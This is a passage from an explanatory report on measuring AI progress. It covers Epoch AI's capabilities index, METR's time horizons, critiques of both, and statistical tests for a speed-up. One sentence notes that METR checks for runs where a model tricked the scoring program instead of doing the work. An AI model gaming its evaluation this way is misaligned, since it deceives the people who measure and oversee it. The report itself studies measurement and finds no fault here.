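Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the scores either. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit size by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These two models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the public index.

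Epoch AI says that only comparisons between models or between rates of growth are meaningful, and that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis's objection applies here, because the gains are equal only by the formula's definition.

### The data

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI had run some of the benchmarks under consistent conditions. The other results came from outside sources, which often used different tools and prompts for different models. When a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest.

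A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. It didn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

The public index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a Bayesian version, which calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score.

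### Growth in capability and time horizons

Among models that set a record when released, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the public index this would be about 13 points a year, with an interval of 11 to 16. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between two familiar models as a yardstick. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05 units, which the frontier covers in just under two years at this rate.

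They also translated capability into METR's time horizons. They took about 60% of the models that METR had measured, fitted a straight line between capability and the log of the horizon, and used the remaining models to check the result:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

In the fit, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons (R² = 0.85). For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, longer than METR's estimate of 137 minutes.

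A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. At that rate the horizon doubles about every four months, which is the figure in a footnote to the paper, although the main text gives five. The uncertainty in the growth rate alone allows a yearly multiple from about 5 to 12.

The combined score predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common with METR's data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though METR's tasks are mainly about software. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but from only about ten models.

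The R² of 0.85 doesn't show that capability scores and horizons measure the same thing. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and longer horizons, and any two measures that rise over time will be correlated, even if they measure different abilities. The formula is still a reasonable way to convert one trend into the other.

### The public index since 2023

The table lists some of the models that set records on the public index, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. The two models that define the scale have no interval.

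| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

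The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would make horizons about seven times as long each year, close to the paper's figure of 7.6. Epoch AI warns that steady progress on the index need not mean steady progress on other measures.

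Records have come at irregular intervals. GPT-4 held the lead for about a year, and every later leader has held it for less than a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Progress seemed to stall again in mid-2026, when no model released between mid-June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, while the trend line rose by more than two points.

By November the frontier was well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of progress at the trend rate. The September trend, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the new record was at the very top of the expected range. Part of the 6-point gap may come from the Bayesian method, which Epoch AI had announced only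 a week earlier, after it had fitted the trend.

### One number for many skills

The formula gives each model a single number for capability, although a model can be better than a rival at programming and worse at interpreting images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work, and found that it predicts most scores well. The average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

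Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-benchVerified. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation.

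The first component captured about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second component had both positive and negative weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
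| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. But its largest positive weights are on tests of using software and carrying out long tasks, which require more than writing code.

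The second component was only slightly larger than those Burnham found in random data of the same size, so it might be partly noise. But the pattern reappears in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which uses separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than expected from their general scores. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

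The first component raises the harder question of why benchmark scores rise together. Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

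If the deep account is right, a rise in the index should bring progress on tasks that no benchmark covers. If the contingent account is right, the index mostly tracks skills that developers have paid to improve, and it could rise faster simply because they spent more on them. Burnham sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent account, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The amount developers invest in specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though this investment would also be worthwhile if training on one task helped with others.

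### Limits of the underlying benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models score well on these tests, and the curve is so flat near zero that tests of very different difficulty have almost the same predicted scores. With a slope of 1, for example, a model would score 1.8% on a test 4 units above its capability and 0.7% on a test 5 units above it. The paper gives these benchmarks much wider error bars, and the estimates should improve as more models do well on them.

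Each new fit can also change the scores of old models. Between Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 and the September 2026 data, GPT-4 rose from 125.8 to 126.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1. Some weaker models' scores changed more, with LLaMA-7B rising from 91.4 to 96.0. Revisions of about a point hardly affect the growth rate at the frontier, but they could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models.

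The index also uses average scores, whereas item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count roughly twice as much. Something similar has happened with FrontierMath, which the current index counts as four benchmarks: the old and corrected versions of both the easier tiers and the hardest tier. Ho and colleagues used averages because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible, and for many benchmarks no more detailed results are published. They recommend collecting question-level results and adapting the method to use them.

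Ho and colleagues also say that their selection of benchmarks probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. The benchmarks that Epoch AI runs itself still lean this way, as 6 of the current 13 are mathematical, including the four versions of FrontierMath. If developers improve these skills faster than others, the index will overstate general progress. Ho and colleagues answer that anyone can apply their method to a different set of benchmarks or weight some more heavily, if enough models have taken the same tests. Anthropic, for example, calculates its own version of the index.

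Epoch AI has also been widening the selection of benchmarks. For example, it recently added EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly. Adding a hard benchmark doesn't slow the index the way new benchmarks slow ASOTA, because the fit allows for its difficulty. It could still widen the measured gap between old and new models, as Lewis suspects happened with the benchmarks that arrived with reasoning models.

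Developers can raise a model's score on the index by publishing only its best results or by training it for popular benchmarks. To reduce the effect of selective reporting, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, and it includes the results whether they are good or bad. Training for benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may understate how far they lag behind the leading companies' models.

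### The record before 2023

The public index leaves out models released before 2023 because too few of them have enough benchmark results. For a study that found a change of pace in April 2024, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and extended the series back to December 2021. It stopped there because it had only two data points from 2019 and 2020.

The early scores are very uncertain. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval of 82 to 110. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia released the following month, scores 110, with an interval of 94 to 127. These intervals are about as wide as two years of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate from before 2023.

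Even in 2023, the measured pace depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Among models that do not use reasoning, the best score rose by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The rate would be almost 9 points a year if GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, and less than 4 if the score were at the top.

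## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its measure, the time horizon, is therefore in minutes and hours instead of arbitrary points.

### From human working times to a horizon

METR collects software tasks that a program can score, and pays professionals to complete them as quickly as possible. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as one hour long, since 30 × 120 = 60².

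Each model then attempts the same tasks with tools for running code. METR currently runs a model six times on every task and checks for cases where it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Every run counts as a success or a failure, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same function as in the ECI. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the model's chance of success is σ(0), or 50%.

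The following hypothetical model shows how METR would read off a horizon.

| Task length | Success rate | Natural log of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 65% | 0.6 |
| 4 hours | 35% | −0.6 |
| 16 hours | 14% | −1.8 |

The log odds of success fall by 1.2 each time the task length quadruples. They reach zero at two hours, the midpoint between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic scale, so that is the model's 50% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, or log odds of 1.39, which the same line reaches at about 24 minutes.

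If a later model's log odds of success are 1.2 higher at every task length, its horizon is eight hours, four times the earlier model's. Its success rate rises from 65% to 86% on one-hour tasks and from 35% to 65% on four-hour tasks. The horizon can therefore grow a lot while performance on tasks of any one length improves by a fairly ordinary amount.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI system works on its own. When models finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

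A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

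Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

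One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so they used their own estimates.

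GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month earlier, at about 50 minutes. That is 1,500 times as long, or 10.6 doublings in six years, which is one every 6.8 months. The later version fits a line to twelve frontier models and estimates a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. It adds OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

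Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single horizon, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI. If the sample contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons changes much less. The choice of success rate also hardly affects the slope. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

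The earliest part of the trend relies on the 66 short tasks, because models before 2023 could do almost nothing else in the collection. Answering a multiple-choice question in three seconds differs from building a program, and success rates jump at the boundary between the two task sets. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks, horizons from 2023 to 2025 grew about 20% faster than the full trend from 2019. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, and o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). The paper therefore already contained signs of a faster pace from 2024, though they came from few models.

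The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work, whereas o1, a reasoning model, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The comparison slightly understates the improvement, since o1 was failing at harder tasks.

To look beyond software, METR applied the method to nine domains in July 2025. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor guide to whether models would succeed. A horizon has little meaning in such a domain, because longer tasks are not reliably harder for models.

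### The January 2026 revision

By late 2025 the best models could complete most of the original tasks, so METR (2026) released a new version of the measure in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old ones had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

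METR recalculated horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. For the oldest, such as GPT-2, it kept the original estimates.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The revision did not change the long-run trend, but it made recent progress look faster. The estimated task length for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models were released 29 months apart, so the doubling time between them fell from about 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The size of any recent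 speed-up in these estimates therefore depends partly on which tasks passed METR's checks.

The software used to test a model also affects its horizon. METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 after the switch, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is random variation between runs, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did reliably better under the old system. On the revised tasks, METR tried three models in both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both.

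A more serious weakness is that people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions. METR relied on estimates for the other 26. Better timing would take a lot of labor. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that each task usually gets about four attempts, so timing 30 tasks of 30 hours each would take about 3,600 hours of skilled work, well over the total for the 2025 paper.

### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

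Within weeks of the revision, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the collection having too few tasks that the model could not do. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR can use the fitted curve to locate the task length at which success falls to 50% only if the model fails enough tasks. With so few failures, a different result on a handful of tasks can move that point by many hours.

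The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to show by itself whether the pace has changed. The upper end of its interval is 13 times the lower end, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace of the revised trend since 2023. If the true horizon is at the lower end, Opus 4.6 was hardly better than Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If it is at the upper end, the horizon doubled nearly four times in under three months.

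In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no formal maximum, but in practice the longest tasks in the collection limit it.

### METR's report of November 2026

METR responded by testing public models on a new, harder set of tasks relevant to AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Many of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, the best model's time horizon had reached 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every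 3.6 months.

That is about twice the pace of the original seven-month trend, but not clearly faster than METR's estimates from January. Those estimates, based on the revised tasks, were a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024, and the new figure falls between the two. The faster recent pace therefore continued through 2026 on a harder set of tasks, but there is little reason to think that it rose further.

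The horizons themselves also roughly fit this pace. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take 17 months, and the report came out 20 months after March 2025. The three-month difference may not matter much, because the model with the longest horizon is not necessarily the newest.

If the frontier horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November, far above the new figure. Starting from five hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the same growth gives 28 hours, very close to what METR measured. So either the February estimate was much too high, the new tasks are harder than the old ones for their length, or progress was slower than the trend. A single trend line through the old and new horizons would need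 to allow for the change of tasks.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. In the 2025 paper, METR counted a continuous score as a success only if it reached human performance. A model that does twice as well as those people gets no more credit than one that equals them, so the time horizon doesn't measure any improvement beyond that point.

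The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless report improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Newsroom America links the gap to how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works well in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was right. If that explanation is correct, horizons on verifiable tasks could keep doubling every few months while judgment improves at a different rate.

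The evaluation-design task cannot yet show how fast models are improving, because if no design is useful, every model scores zero, however close some of them came. The result does show a limit on what models could do in late 2026. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models struggled with them.

The change of pace greatly affects forecasts. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. This assumes that the trend for day-long tasks also holds for tasks of several weeks, which nobody has tested.

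### Unrealistic tasks and the 50% threshold

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers, partly because its tasks are too artificial. A program scores every task, so none can depend much on taste or on deciding what is worth doing. None involves working with other people or AI agents. Few have tight resource limits or severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin takes this list from Kwa and colleagues' own paper and credits them for admitting the problem.

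Kwa and colleagues tested whether the "messiness" of tasks affects the trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of equal length, but they improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half. This is fair evidence that moderate messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because even the messiest tasks had clear instructions and an automatic score. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

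Companies' internal results also suggest that AI has shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% threshold because generative AI's main problem has been unreliability, which a graph of tasks that a model completes half the time does not address. He was writing in May 2026, after commentators had worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, and pointed out that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. Naam gives Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours at 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

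METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so it expects the same of higher thresholds. It cannot measure a 99% horizon directly because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few scoring errors could ruin the result by making a reliable model look unreliable. The agreement between the two thresholds is a good answer to Marcus about the speed of progress. It doesn't help someone who needs a system that almost never fails, because the 99% horizon could be far shorter than the 80% one even if both double at the same rate.

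Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, rather than from larger models. METR tests models together with their tools, so its results can't separate the contribution of each. The distinction matters for predicting whether the trend will continue, but it doesn't reduce the measured improvement.

### Errors in the human times

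Witkin also objects that METR based its times on a small, unrepresentative group of people. The times could be too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long as a guide to professional work, because its testers lacked the background knowledge that people gain on the job. METR's own engineers fixed faults in METR's code much faster than contractors did. Kwa and colleagues found that models did about as well on this work as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the engineers' times predicted.

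On the other hand, averaging only the successful attempts makes the times too short. On the longer tasks of the 2025 paper, 272 of 558 human attempts failed. Many of the people who failed would presumably have needed more time than those who succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published nine days after METR's November report, measured how much such errors matter. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose times METR had to estimate.

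| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Including uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% longer |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a systematic error as large as the one in the last row, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but the horizon could still be doubling about every 3.6 months.

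If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, but it changes if the factor varies with the length of the task. This probably happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come with estimated times for an engineer who already knows the code a little. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suggest the estimates may be too low mainly for the easier tasks, which would make the horizons of earlier, weaker models too short and exaggerate the growth since then.

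ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this kind. METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger testers. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and the true horizon has grown faster than METR reports. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the one-minute tasks. An eight-hour task would then take the slower group 16 hours, so progress from one minute to that level would be 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time would be 10% shorter than measured. Even a twofold difference between testers would therefore have only a modest effect over so many doublings. The effect could be larger over a shorter period if the quality of the testers changed sharply within a narrow range of task lengths.

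### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a curve whose slope could vary, and fitted it to the models' successes and failures. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all twelve of their measures of accuracy.

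The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is only slightly harder for models than a typical 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

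A flat stretch like this can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. A model's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability. If ability rises by *g* units a year and each doubling of task length adds *s* units of difficulty, the horizon doubles *g*/*s* times a year. Where *s* is small, the horizon doubles more often, even if *g* stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that ability rises by a steady two units a year, and that each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2.

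| Growth in horizon | Doublings | Doubling time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 1.2 months | 5 months |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 6 months | 18 months |

The horizon's growth speeds up fivefold and then returns to its old pace, even though ability improves at a constant rate throughout. Someone who fitted one trend up to 2 minutes and another from 2 minutes to 4 hours would get doubling times of 6 months and 3.3 months, and would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly doubled in speed. The second trend would look fast only because it started with the flat stretch.

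The dates make this a real concern for METR's record. The horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Frontier models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch in the two years when the faster trend seems to have begun.

The distortion has little effect on METR's published horizons, however. METR's straight-line method fits each model's results on tasks of every length, from seconds to many hours, so the flat stretch in one part of the range has limited influence. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did.

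The false speed-up in the table would therefore appear in a graph of corrected horizons but hardly at all in METR's graph. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, METR's figures are unreliable as measures of time, and some of the corrected values lie outside METR's 95% intervals. But METR's trend still tracks ability on these tasks well, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The flat stretch cannot explain growth since early 2025 in either set of horizons, because the best models' horizons have been longer than 30 minutes since then.

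The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond the 30 hours that METR's older tasks cover. If a one-week task is hardly harder for AI than a two-day one, corrected horizons will jump from days to weeks without a matching gain in ability. If difficulty instead rises steeply beyond 30 hours, perhaps because longer projects require more judgment, the horizon will seem to stall while models improve as fast as before.

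## Statistical tests for a change of pace

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves from 2019 to 2023 and then to 2024. This suggests a speed-up but is not a statistical test for one, because the three periods overlap and the shortest contains few models. When METR first noticed a faster trend in 2024, only six data points supported it, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. A proper test checks whether a line that bends fits the whole record better than a straight line, by more than chance would explain.

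### How a breakpoint is estimated

The breakpoint is the date at which the fitted line changes slope. The usual formula for a line with one bend is:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *y* is the score, *t* is the date and *τ* is the breakpoint. The line rises by *b* a year before *τ*, where the last term is zero, and by *b* + *c* a year afterwards. For each possible *τ*, a program finds the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimize the sum of the squared errors, then picks the *τ* with the smallest sum.

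A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it becomes straight when *c* is zero. It almost always fits a little better, since *c* and *τ* can be adjusted to match random noise. Adding more adjustable numbers brings the curve still closer to the data. A curve with 17 of them can pass exactly through 17 random points, but it would be useless for predicting the eighteenth.

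Statisticians therefore penalise flexibility. Two common scores, for which lower is better, are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC):

AIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

*S* is the sum of squared errors, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the curve. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC, and is worth including only if it reduces the first term by more than that.

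Even these penalties can be too small for a breakpoint. Trying thousands of dates and keeping the best gives a line far more chances to match noise than one extra number suggests. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgment about experiments with that of human experts, shows how much this matters. Its researchers tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after it, and calculated an F-statistic:

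*F* = ((*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2) / (*S*₂/(*n* − 4))

*S*₁ is the squared error of a single line and *S*₂ that of the two separate lines, so a large *F* means that splitting the record reduced the error a lot. Two of the benchmark's measures had their largest *F* on the same date, 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The researchers accepted a break in one measure. For the other, *F* reached 7.2, which would usually be significant for a date fixed in advance. After allowing for the search over dates, the *p*-value was 0.12. Noise around an unchanged trend would produce a peak that high about 12% of the time, so the researchers kept the single line.

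### The April 2024 break

In December 2025 Epoch AI searched for a breakpoint in its capabilities index, the ECI, using 149 models from the previous four years. It fitted the trend line to the 17 models that had set a record when released. Of 5,000 candidate dates for the breakpoint, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

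The bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI calculated that the AIC difference makes the bent line 13.5 times as well supported as the straight one, but a standard correction for small samples would cut that ratio to about 4 or less. The published figures imply that the straight line already explained about 94% of the variation in the records, compared with 96.5% for the bent line.

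Epoch AI then resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend is March 2023 to August 2024. Some speed-up on this index is therefore fairly likely, but its size and date are uncertain.

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, found a very similar break in their own data from 2023 onward. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. On the public index, these rates would be about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year. When the researchers added the sparse results from before 2023, the ratio fell to 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. The two analyses used largely the same benchmark scores, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

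In the longer data, GPT-4 scores about 0.6 units higher than an early version of GPT-3, and GPT-5 scores about 1.0 units higher than GPT-4. Many people nevertheless found GPT-5 the smaller advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the gain less noticeable, or that the scores of the early models are wrong.

METR's time horizons are a better check because they come from different tasks and a different method. Epoch AI found an acceleration there too, but it was smaller (40%) and later (October 2024). The blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted a bent line to METR's frontier models thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of them each time. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and the middle 90% ranged from January 2023 to May 2024. So even for a single measure, the estimated date depends on which models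 the analyst includes and how they fit the line.

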